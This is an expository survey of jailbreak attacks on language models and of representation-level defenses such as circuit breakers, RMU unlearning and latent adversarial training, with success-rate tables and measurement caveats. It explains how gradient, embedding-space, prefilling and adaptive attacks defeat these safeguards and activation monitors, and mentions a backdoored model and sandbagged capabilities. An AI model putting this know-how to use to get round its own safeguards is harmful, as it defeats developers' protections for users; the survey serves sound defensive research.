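# White-box attacks, API-only attackers and the value of representation-level defenses

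## What an attacker can reach, and what makes a defense valuable

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce an answer its developer trained it to withhold, such as working malware or instructions for a weapon. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides defenses against jailbreaks into system-level defenses, which leave the model unchanged and mostly filter its inputs and outputs, and model-level defenses, which alter the model itself. Representation-level defenses read or change the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer. The best known are circuit breakers, a family of training methods from 2024 that disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful output. Researchers have broken several representation-level defenses on open models, often with tools that a customer of a closed model does not have.

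Following a request through a model shows what those tools are. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, and the intermediate results at each layer are called activations. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs, determine what each layer computes. The model then outputs a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities and picks the next token, usually with some randomness, which is controlled by a setting called temperature.

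A gradient measures how much a result would change if each input or weight changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and an attacker can use them to find which small change to an input would make a refusal less likely.

The vocabulary is finite, so only finitely many embeddings correspond to tokens, but the space of possible vectors is continuous. An attacker who can write vectors directly into the model can therefore choose points that no typed text would produce.

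### Levels of access

The most restricted attacker works only through a chat window. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) studied red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, with this level of access. They could hold multi-turn conversations and choose among three temperatures. They could not see activations or output probabilities, write the opening words of the model's reply, or use the private marker for the start of the model's turn.

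An API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model, can be less restrictive than this even when it handles only text. A program can send requests in bulk, and some APIs let the customer rewrite the model's earlier replies in a conversation. Li and colleagues, describing API access in 2024, list such rewriting as something chat users cannot do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines three settings, and the text-only API matches the narrowest, black-box access with generation only, in which the attacker may send any input but sees only the final output.

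Their middle setting also gives the attacker the model's scores for all possible tokens. The scores can show how close a refused attempt came to working, which the text of a refusal doesn't, and an automated search can use them to improve its attempts. An API that returned scores for only a few likely tokens would give an attacker more than text alone but less than the full set of scores.

White-box access gives an attacker the most access to a model. The attacker has the architecture and weights, can observe internal states, and can compute gradients of any internal or output value with respect to the inputs or weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. Two kinds of attack become possible that have no direct counterpart in text: embedding-space attacks, which optimize the input vectors themselves, and weight-access attacks, which alter the weights or activations while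 the model runs.

White-box access also helps with a third kind of attack, which produces ordinary text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a widely used method, uses gradients to search for a string of tokens that the attacker appends to a request. Finding the string requires white-box access, but anyone who can send text to the model can then use it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct attacks, which an attacker develops on the target itself, from transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on another model and then uses on the target. An embedding-space attack can't be transferred in this way unless someone can turn its vectors back into tokens. Li and colleagues drew a similar line. For comparison, they ran two gradient-based attacks that produce text, although these required more access than their chat-window setting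 allowed. They excluded attacks that modify a model's internals, and they counted optimized input vectors among these. White-box attacks therefore differ greatly in their prospects against a model behind an API.

More access does not guarantee a better attack. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based methods unreliable for language models, because small changes in wording have large, unpredictable effects and the search has to end on valid tokens. They generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text.

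### How to count a success

Nearly all studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer under a stated counting rule. The rule does a lot of work. HarmBench, a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors (400 in text, 110 involving images), supplies a standard version. An attack writes test cases for a behavior, the target model answers each of them once with no randomness, and an automated classifier marks the answers:

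ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here N is the number of test cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to test case xᵢ, and c is 1 if that answer exhibits the behavior y and 0 otherwise.

Other studies allow several tries per request and record a success if any of them works. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for independent tries. If each output succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K outputs is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 10% and 20 outputs, the same attack on the same model has a success rate of 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

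The formula holds for a single request with a fixed p, but applying it to the average across a set of requests can be misleading. If every request succeeds on 10% of tries, 88% of them are expected to succeed at least once in 20 tries. If a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average per try is still 10%, but only 10% of the requests succeed at least once in 20 tries. A single-try success rate is therefore not enough to predict how a defense will hold up against an attacker who keeps asking.

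Some published comparisons have mixed success rates based on one response per request with rates based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which a new method scored 89% against 31% for GCG, and found that the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from while GCG had one. They also sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model, 50 times each with highly varied sampling, and recorded at least one success for 83% of the requests. The study that supplied the requests had reported 31% for single answers, and below 60% for most of the jailbreaks it tried on that model. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were not clearly harmful, so the numbers are not exactly comparable. Still, repeated sampling can account for a good part of a jailbreak's apparent success.

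An attack's measured success rate also depends on who judges the answers. Human marking is slow and expensive, so most studies use an automated judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with written instructions. Nguyen and colleagues used three such judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. Attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but in 2.7% when a language model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

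A judge can also distort a comparison while being equally accurate on both sides of it. If α is the true success rate, the rate a study should expect to measure is

(true positive rate × α) + (false positive rate × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first system and mostly missed successes on the second, the measured rates can be 60% and 46%, which makes the second system look safer even though the true rates are equal.

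This matters for testing a defense, because a defense changes what the model's answers look like. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on more than 6,000 answers to adversarial prompts, and on balanced samples the judges did little better than chance. These answers were harder to judge than a full set would be, because people labeled only those that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy plain refusals. The paper tested no defended models, but it warns that circuit breakers may make judging even harder, since they train a model to produce gibberish when it encounters unsafe content.

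Even with perfect judging, the attack success rate (ASR) depends on when you consider an attack over. Li and colleagues report an ASR of 70.4% for their human attackers against one commercial circuit-breaker model, or 77.5% if answers obtained after the breaker fired also count.

### Four things "valuable" can mean

The strictest standard for a defense is that no attack succeeds at a stated level of access, so one confirmed success refutes a claim to meet it. Nasr and colleagues apply this standard. They assume an attacker with ample computing power, as is usual in computer security, and study whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day is not secure in the sense that cryptography is. People disagree about whether a company should hold its safeguards to this standard.

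A defense may also be worth having because it makes attacks take more effort, even if they all succeed eventually. Showing this requires measuring the effort, such as queries, computing time or hours of skilled labor, that the same attack takes with and without the defense. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against budget for this reason. ASR alone is a poor measure of effort. Across the four defenses that Li and colleagues attacked, the average time for a successful jailbreak ranged from 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, and the defense with the lowest ASR was not the slowest to break. Closed models add obstacles that laboratory tests leave out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models from its audit partly because sending them harmful requests frequently led to account suspensions.

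Or the attacker gets an answer, but a worse one. HarmBench cannot detect this, and that is by design: a malware script with incorrect code still counts as a success, because the benchmark measures whether the model tried. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the quality of answers separately. They made models treat mathematics and biology questions as forbidden, jailbroke them, and marked the answers against known solutions. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

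tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy here covers only the questions the model did not refuse, so it measures the quality of the answers separately from how well the attack overcomes refusals. Some attacks barely reduce accuracy, while others cut it by up to 92% on mathematics.

Defenders would be unwise to count on that loss, because Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that it shrinks as models improve. Across a range of jailbreaks, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. Both studies measure how the attack affects the answer, not whether a representation-level defense degrades the answers that get past it. Testing that would require running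 the same attacks with the defense on and off.

A defense that is weak alone can still strengthen other safeguards. Mazeika and colleagues suggest why: an output filter fails if a jailbroken model can write its answer in a code the filter doesn't recognize, but a defense inside the model might stop the answer before it reaches the filter. How much the combination helps depends on whether the two fail on the same attacks. Suppose a filter lets through 10% of attacks and an internal defense lets through 50%. If the failures are unrelated, 5% get past both. If every attack that beats the filter also beats the defense, 10% still get through. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by testing each defense alone, which is what they usually do. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense in isolation, and Li and colleagues added no filters or guard models to theirs.

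Suppose a team downloads an open model with circuit breakers, optimizes the vectors fed into it, and gets harmful answers to 90 of 100 requests by HarmBench's criteria. This shows that the defense does not stop every white-box attacker, though a single genuine success would have been enough to show that. The team did not run the attack on the undefended model, so it does not know whether the defense made the attack take more effort. It had no filter in place, so it cannot tell what the defense would add to one, and it did not check whether the answers were correct. The team also wrote vectors directly into the model, which an attacker who can only send text cannot do.

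Much of the poor reputation of representation-level defenses comes from experiments like these. Which of the attacks would still work for someone who can only send text through an API? And have researchers' tests made the defenses look worse, or better, than they would be in production?

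## How representation-level defenses work and how their authors tested them

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced the defense that many later attacks target. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model can still produce a harmful answer once an attacker gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers address this weakness by disrupting the internal states behind a harmful answer, so it should matter much less how the attacker got the model to start one.

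### Representation rerouting

The main training method, representation rerouting (RR), needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful material that Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored language model. They removed examples that closely resembled the HarmBench requests they later used for testing. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the model already refuses harmful requests, the retain set also includes examples of refusals, so that training doesn't damage its ability to refuse.

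Training on the circuit breaker set requires the model to enter a harmful internal state, but a model that refuses well responds to harmful requests by preparing a refusal instead. Zou and colleagues got around this by deleting the requests and keeping the harmful answers. Adding this text to the set cut the average success rate of six attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model, from 5.8% to 2.5%.

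Training uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other has small trainable matrices attached to its lower layers, and only these change. At each step both copies process the same harmful text, and the training software compares their activations at layers 10 and 20:

rerouting loss = ReLU(cosine similarity of original and current vector)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

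Suppose the original vector is (1, 0) and the current one is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is their dot product, 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the loss is 0.6. Training turns the current vector away from the original. At (0, 1) the two are at a right angle and the loss is 0. At (−0.6, 0.8) the cosine similarity is −0.6, but ReLU keeps the loss at 0, so turning the vector past a right angle doesn't lower the loss.

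Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so many directions lie at right angles to the original one, and the loss is the same for all of them. Training therefore moves the model out of the harmful state without giving it a sensible state to move to, which is why a model with circuit breakers tends to produce gibberish instead of refusing. Zou and colleagues mention steering toward refusal as an option and leave it to future work.

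The retain loss discourages changes to the model's vectors on text from the retain set. It is the straight-line distance (the L2 norm of the difference) between the two copies' vectors on that text. If the two vectors in the example came from the retain set, the loss would be about 0.89, and it would fall to zero only if the changed vector returned to (1, 0).

The total loss adds the two with weights that change during training. At step t of T,

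rerouting weight = α(1 − t/2T)

retain weight = α × t/2T

For Llama-3-8B, α is 10 and T is 150. The weight on disrupting harmful states starts at 10, falls to 7.5 at step 75, and ends at 5. Over the same steps, the weight on preserving the other states rises from 0 to 2.5 and then to 5. Training takes 20 minutes on one processor.

RR alters the model's weights rather than adding a mechanism that interrupts the model as it runs, so the altered model takes no more compute to run than the original. When Zou and colleagues wrote the opening of a harmful reply for the model, its activations diverged sharply from the original's before it had generated any tokens. On a second model, Mistral-7B, disguising a key word delayed the change until the model had started writing. The researchers suggest that a separate classifier could detect this divergence and stop the reply.

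### Results at each level of access

Zou and colleagues tested RR on HarmBench requests, scoring the responses with the benchmark's classifier and checking its labels by hand. The table gives attack success rates in percent, ordered roughly by how much access each attack needs.

| What the attacker needs | Attack | Llama-3-8B | With RR | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | None: the plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
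| Text only | Jailbreaks written by people | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text only | Translation into other languages | 19.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Text only | TAP-T: prompts from an automated search on another model | 17.4 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Text only, repeated queries | PAIR: a second language model keeps rewriting the request | 18.7 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Text, plus the opening words of the reply | Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
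| The model's output scores | AutoDAN: an evolutionary search for prompts | 3.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradients | GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Control of the input vectors | Embedding-space attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
| Control of the activations | RepE: adds a vector that suppresses refusal | 91.2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| | Average | 38.1 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The average falls by 90%, but prefilling and the attacks on vectors and activations account for two thirds of the original model's average. Across the five text-only rows, the average still falls by 81%, from 15.2% to 2.9%. The model lost little general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, went from 8.05 to 8.00.

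PAIR deserves the most attention from someone running a model behind an API, because it needs only text and RR reduced its success by just 60%, the smallest reduction in the table. Text attacks did even better relative to the others on Mistral-7B. With RR, PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests, TAP-T on 17.5%, the embedding-space attack on 15.7%, and the attack on activations on 6.2%.

This should not happen if the white-box attacks are as strong as they can be. An attacker who controls the input vectors can always feed in the vectors of an ordinary text prompt, so their best attack is at least as good as the best text attack. Zou and colleagues call the embedding-space attack an unrealistically strong threat and use it to represent the worst case. Their version was much weaker than the worst case, and researchers who later re-tested RR with a stronger one reached a 100% success rate.

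Cygnet, the closed model in the last column, is a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Zou and colleagues don't say how much each part contributes, so we can't credit the zeros in its column to RR alone.

They also trained circuit breakers into agents, which are models that act by calling functions, such as one that sends an email, and into models that accept images. On 100 harmful requests to an agent built on Llama-3-8B, RR cut compliance from 58% to 8%. Major providers let customers force a reply to begin with a chosen function call, which has much the same effect as prefilling. When function calls were forced this way, RR cut compliance from 82% to 14%. In the image test, the attacker had access to gradients. Images optimized to produce harmful answers worked on 91.0% of 133 requests against the original model and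 on 14.3% after RR.

### Is the method attack-agnostic?

Zou and colleagues call their approach attack-agnostic. They argue that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but the model must pass through a harmful internal state to produce a harmful answer, and that state does not depend on the attack. A defender who disrupts it therefore needs examples of harmful output but does not need to predict how attackers will ask for it.

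A comparison on Mistral-7B supports this. R2D2, an earlier defense that trains a model against GCG, let through 7.8% of GCG attacks, compared with 11.2% for RR, but it also let through 59.9% of PAIR attacks and 68.7% of TAP-T attacks. RR did much better on both without training on any attack. However, its developers did use ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to help choose the training settings.

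In an ablation, which varies one part of a method at a time, Zou and colleagues split the harmful training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within a model's own category but weaker in the others, which limits what they can claim for the defense. Protection carried over better from broad categories, such as harmful and illegal activities, than from narrow ones, such as cybercrime. They conclude that robustness largely depends on how close the training harms are to the tested ones, although the differences were smaller on Mistral-7B.

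So RR may not depend on the type of attack, but it does depend on which harms the circuit breaker set covers. This is still a real advance, because listing the kinds of output a company wants to prevent is easier than listing every possible jailbreak. But an attacker doesn't need white-box access to exploit a gap in the list. A text request for a kind of harm that the set covers badly might be enough.

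A second limit is that Zou and colleagues claim robustness only for single-turn conversations, with one message from the attacker and one answer. Over several turns, an attacker can split a task into parts that look harmless, and it's far from clear that each part produces the kind of internal state that RR disrupts. In tests by Li, Han and colleagues, human attackers working over multiple turns usually beat a commercial circuit-breaker model.

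Some harmful behaviors may also have no single characteristic state to disrupt. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) applied circuit breakers to a model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made it declare its hatred of the user in one fixed phrase. Automatic scoring suggested that the defense worked. But when they read the outputs, they found that disrupting this phrase had left similar ways of carrying out the behavior open, and the model sometimes expressed the same sentiment in other words.

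Automatic scoring can also make RR look worse than it is. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) discusses the REINFORCE attack, which has a high success rate against circuit breakers according to the HarmBench judge. The answers often begin to stutter partway through, which makes most of them unusable, but HarmBench still counts these as full successes.

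Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. "Blocking" would be more accurate, because *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) found that a capability blocked by representation rerouting (RR) returns when someone removes the added matrices, which an API customer cannot do.

### Reading activations without changing them

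Zou and colleagues also tried monitoring the model without changing it. They trained activation probes, called harmfulness probes, on the same two sets of text. One was a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, and the other was a small neural network. The probe checks every token of the reply as the model writes it. If the probe flags any token as harmful, the system stops the reply and substitutes a refusal. To make the comparison fair, they set the probes' thresholds so that false alarms on ordinary conversations were about as common as refusals from the RR model.

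Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the linear probe, 6.8% with the neural-network probe and 3.1% with RR. On Mistral-7B it fell from 80.6% to 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%, respectively. RR had the lowest average on both models, but on Mistral the embedding-space attack succeeded less often against the neural-network probe (13.0%) than against RR (15.7%).

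These attackers did not know that the probe existed. When an attacker runs GCG on a model with RR, the gradients pass through the altered weights, so the search automatically accounts for the defense. A probe is separate from the model, and an attack that optimizes only for a harmful answer does not also optimize the activations to avoid detection. The comparison therefore favors the probes, as Zou and colleagues point out. They add that probes are generally easy to defeat, and attribute the good results to monitoring the entire reply.

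JBShield is a detector that uses a model's activations to identify jailbreaks. Standard GCG had a 0% success rate against it, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 53.4% for an adaptive attack that also optimized against the detection rule.

The same paper then proposes Representation Trajectory Verification, a detector that is harder to fool. It measures how closely the activations align with the model's refusal direction, a direction associated with declining a request, at several layers and token positions. These measurements form a 15-number fingerprint, and the detector flags prompts with unusual fingerprints. An attacker has to make all 15 numbers look normal at once. Even when the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its threshold, the strongest attack succeeded only 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. The detector's own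 designers ran these tests, and outside attackers may do better.

*NeuroArmor* (2026) both reads and changes activations. It compares a prompt's activations with those from safe variants of the prompt and, if they differ too much, moves the prompt's activations toward the safe ones. Steering only these prompts worked better than steering every prompt. However, the paper says that setting the threshold for harmless requests is still difficult and that claims about deployment would need broader tests, including adaptive ones.

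### Unlearning with RMU

RR grew out of Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method with a different purpose. RMU aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, so that even a successful jailbreak yields little. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) were thinking of closed models, where the provider removes the knowledge before customers get access. Their benchmark contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need but leave out the most sensitive details.

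RMU works at a chosen layer. On hazardous text, training pushes the activations toward a random vector, usually a long one. On other text, it keeps them where they were. In simplified form, with c setting the length of the random vector and α the weight of the second term:

loss = ‖current − c × random vector‖² + α‖current − original‖²

The first term applies to the hazardous text and the second to everything else. RMU pushes harmful states toward a set target, while RR only pushes them away from their original direction. When Zou and colleagues replaced their own loss with a version of the RMU loss, training failed on Llama-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, attacks succeeded less often than with RR, at an average rate of 2.8% compared with 7.0%, but the model lost more of its conversational ability.

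An early version of the method, which Li, Pan and colleagues called CUT, used a more meaningful direction. They recorded the model's activations when a prompt described it as a novice in a hazardous field and when one described it as an expert, then trained the model along the difference. On the open model Zephyr-7B, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, so the method removed more than its designers wanted.

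Li, Pan and colleagues also ran GCG on two questions. It extracted the answers from the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate. More informatively, linear probes trained on the unlearned models' activations picked the right answers barely more often than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that the knowledge was not merely hidden.

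A later experiment casts doubt on this. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) took a Zephyr-7B model after RMU and retrained it repeatedly on just two passages of hazardous text. Its biology score recovered to 50.3%, compared with 62.5% for the original model in their tests. Two passages can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must have survived in an easily reactivated form. Because this attack changes the weights, it doesn't show whether a customer with text-only access could also reactivate the knowledge with a prompt.

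Newer unlearning methods mostly try to reduce the collateral damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing activations indiscriminately and proposes choosing which features to disturb. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that, on Llama-3-8B and a 34-billion-parameter model, its method scores lower than RMU on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions and slightly higher on general knowledge. The retraining experiment shows that lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence that a method stops attackers.

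### Training against attacks on the activations

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and teaches it to behave well anyway. Finding text attacks is slow, and a model that learns to resist one kind may still fall for another. Latent adversarial training attacks the activations instead. The version by Sheshadri and colleagues alternates two steps. Write f for the early part of the model, g for the rest, x for the request and δ for a disturbance of limited size:

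1. Find the δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) most likely to produce a harmful answer.
2. Adjust the weights so that g(f(x) + δ) produces a harmless answer anyway.

The disturbance affects only the request's tokens. It works best when applied to several layers at once, usually four spaced evenly through the model. This method teaches the model to recover when pushed toward harmful states, whereas RR makes those states unusable. The developer acts as a white-box attacker during training, even if users will only ever be able to send the model text.

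Sheshadri and colleagues combined the method with refusal training and with adversarial training on the input vectors. On Llama-3-8B, the combination cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 6.8% and eliminated successes from many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of compliance. The model's general knowledge score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. All the tests used text or prefilling, so they provide little evidence of how the model would fare against an embedding-space attack. The reported attack success rates may also be too high, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automated judge recorded were false positives.

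Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, found a way to choose the disturbance with less computation. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The result, the refusal feature, is a direction that separates requests the model tends to refuse from those it tends to answer. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all moved activations away from refusal along this direction. When Yu and colleagues restored the feature to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working.

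This gives some support to the idea that very different attacks do similar things inside a model. However, these attacks all suppress the signal to refuse, while RR targets the harmful states that come afterward.

Refusal-feature adversarial training removes this signal from harmful requests in some training passes and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so that refusal no longer depends on one direction that an attacker can suppress. It needs about a tenth of the computation of latent adversarial training because it doesn't search for the worst disturbance. On Llama-3-8B, it Reduced the success rate of an attack that removes the refusal feature while the model runs, which requires control of the activations, from 53.3% to 10.4%. Some GCG prompts still got through by pushing the model into Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues had computed the feature from fairly standard English, and they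 suggest using more varied language.

Three of these methods were tested by their own designers against GCG and PAIR on the same open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives each attack's success rate, in percent, before and after each defense.

| Defense | GCG before | GCG after | PAIR before | PAIR after | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 44.5 | 2.5 | 18.7 | 7.5 | HarmBench classifier, with manual checks |
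| Latent adversarial training | 19.7 | 0.9 | 8.9 | 3.3 | StrongREJECT, an automated grader |
| Refusal-feature adversarial training | 27.1 | 13.3 | 29.9 | 11.5 | Average of three automated judges |

The "before" columns describe an undefended model, yet PAIR's success rate on it ranges from 8.9% to 29.9%. The requests, attack settings and judges differ too much to rank the defenses by the "after" columns. Yu and colleagues also tested a latent-adversarially trained model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. They measured a 20.7% success rate for PAIR, while Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 3.3% for their method. When Yu and colleagues compared the two defenses, latent adversarial training did better against GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%) and refusal-feature training did better against PAIR. An attacker with text-only access can run PAIR directly but would have to generate GCG prompts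 on another model, so the PAIR comparison is more relevant to an API.

### Giving harmful states somewhere to go

Simko and colleagues note that RR's loss moves harmful states away from their old positions and keeps harmless ones in place, but does not keep the two groups apart or gather the harmful states together. RepBend, an intermediate method, also gathers the harmful states, but it is hard to train because its loss can fall without limit.

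Their solution comes from contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar things close together and dissimilar things far apart. For a harmful state, the loss is

ReLU(distance to the harmful cluster − distance to the old position + margin)

where the cluster is the average of the new harmful states. If those distances are 0.4 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the state is closer to the cluster than to its old position by at least the margin. A matching loss keeps each harmless state closer to its own old position than to the harmful cluster. In principle, the model can then learn one uniform response to everything in the cluster, such as a refusal.

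Simko and colleagues also borrow from adversarial training. A plain harmful request often triggers a refusal, so they insert a small attack network between two layers and train it to draw out harmful answers. The defense then learns from the internal states this produces. They report that, compared with earlier representation-level defenses, theirs reduced the success rate of embedding-space attacks on Llama 3 8B from 29% to 5%, and that of a text attack combining REINFORCE with GCG from 14% to 0%.

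Easley and Farquhar intervene earlier, at the point where a model interprets its instructions. Their method, Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA), uses pairs of instructions. For jailbreaks, each pair contains a harmful request that the model refuses and a similar request with something added that gets past the refusal. Training makes the model's response to the second match the original model's response to the first by reducing the difference between their token probabilities. Ideally, the later layers then receive the same representation for a disguised request as for a plain one, and the model refuses both.

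Ordinary training could achieve this match by changing how the model writes its answer, while leaving how it processes the instruction unchanged. LIRA prevents this by blocking the gradients that would change weights through the response tokens, so only the processing of the instruction can adapt. Easley and Farquhar argue that this generalizes better, because a defender no longer has to cover the many ways a model might act on a harmful instruction. It also avoids RR's gibberish, since the model is trained to give a response it can already produce.

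AdLIRA, an adversarial version, alternates between training two parts of the model. The first third of the layers learns to represent harmful instructions in new ways that bring back the bad behavior, and the middle third learns to neutralize those representations. For unlearning, a classifier replaces the pairs because it is hard to determine how a model without the hazardous knowledge would have answered. The classifier learns to recognize hazardous instructions from the activations, and the model learns to make them unrecognizable.

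Easley and Farquhar tested jailbreak resistance with PEZ, an attack that uses gradients to search for a prompt made of ordinary tokens, and gave it several tries per request. It succeeded on 57.1% of requests against Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The rate was 22.2% with circuit breakers, 19.0% with LIRA and 1.5% with AdLIRA. Easley and Farquhar trained the circuit-breaker version themselves, on a model that Zou and colleagues, who developed circuit breakers, did not use. The developers might have got better results with their method. Plain LIRA was only slightly better than circuit breakers, so nearly all of AdLIRA's gain over them came from the adversarial loop. All three defenses did far worse against an embedding-space attack.

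## Attacks on the input embeddings of open models

Someone with a model's weights can feed in vectors that match no token and use gradients to optimize them. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general attack on open models. The developers of circuit breakers tested their own defense with an embedding-space attack that builds on this work, and a stronger version of that attack later broke the defense.

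### The objective

The attacker leaves the harmful request as it is and adds n extra vectors to it. They also choose a target, usually an opening sentence in which the model agrees to help. The search then looks for the vectors that make this target most likely:

minimize over v₁, …, vₙ: L = −log P(target | request, v₁, …, vₙ)

P is the probability that the model writes the whole target, the product of the probabilities of the target's tokens. If better vectors raise P from 1% to 90%, L falls from 4.6 to 0.1. At each step, the attacker computes how L would respond to a small change in each number of each vector, then changes all the numbers at once. The model's weights stay fixed. Schwinn and colleagues did not limit how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to see the model's worst behavior.

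The target contains only the agreement, so the model has to produce the harmful content itself. A model that has begun to agree tends to continue. Prefilling exploits the same tendency, except that the attacker writes the opening words instead of getting the model to generate them.

An attacker who has the weights can also fit one set of vectors to many requests, then reuse it on new requests without searching again. Schwinn and colleagues fitted such a set on half of HarmBench's standard requests and tested it on the other half. It worked on 91.6% of the unseen requests for Llama 2 7B, 97.5% for Mistral-7B with circuit breakers and 96.25% for Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers.

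### Why unrestricted vectors nearly always succeed

Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and each token's embedding consists of 4,096 numbers. An attacker who adds 20 tokens can choose among 128,000^20 texts, or about 10^102, so specifying one takes about 340 bits. An attacker who adds 20 vectors instead can adjust 81,920 numbers almost continuously. Specifying those numbers takes about 1.3 million bits if each is stored in 16 bits.

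Nobody could try 10^102 texts, so the attacker's search method matters as much as the number of possible texts. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change. An attacker who edits embeddings directly can make changes that small, but one who edits text must swap one token for another, whose embedding may be too far away for the prediction to hold. GCG therefore tests many candidate swaps. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, GCG took more than 22 minutes on average, and the embedding-space attack took less than two seconds.

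In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues (2025) searched for vectors that would make a model print strings of random characters, which it almost certainly had not seen in training. One vector was enough for a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. Some searches got stuck, but none needed more than ten restarts.

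An attacker who can choose input vectors freely can force outputs that no short text prompt could. With randomness turned off, a model gives one answer to each prompt, so one-token prompts from a vocabulary of 128,000 can produce at most 128,000 different answers. The character set that Chen and colleagues used allows about 10^296 strings of 150 characters, and even 20-token prompts could produce only a tiny fraction of them. Text attacks on a defended model may still succeed, because any of a huge number of harmful answers would satisfy the attacker.

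Chen and colleagues explain the result by comparing the attack to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a few input vectors instead of the weights. An embedding-space attack is prompt tuning with a single example, so it is more like retraining a small part of the system than asking it a question. Schwinn and colleagues' comparison with ordinary fine-tuning fits this view. Fine-tuning Llama 2 for fifty steps gave a success rate of 88.8%, and training a shared set of vectors reached the same rate after nine steps.

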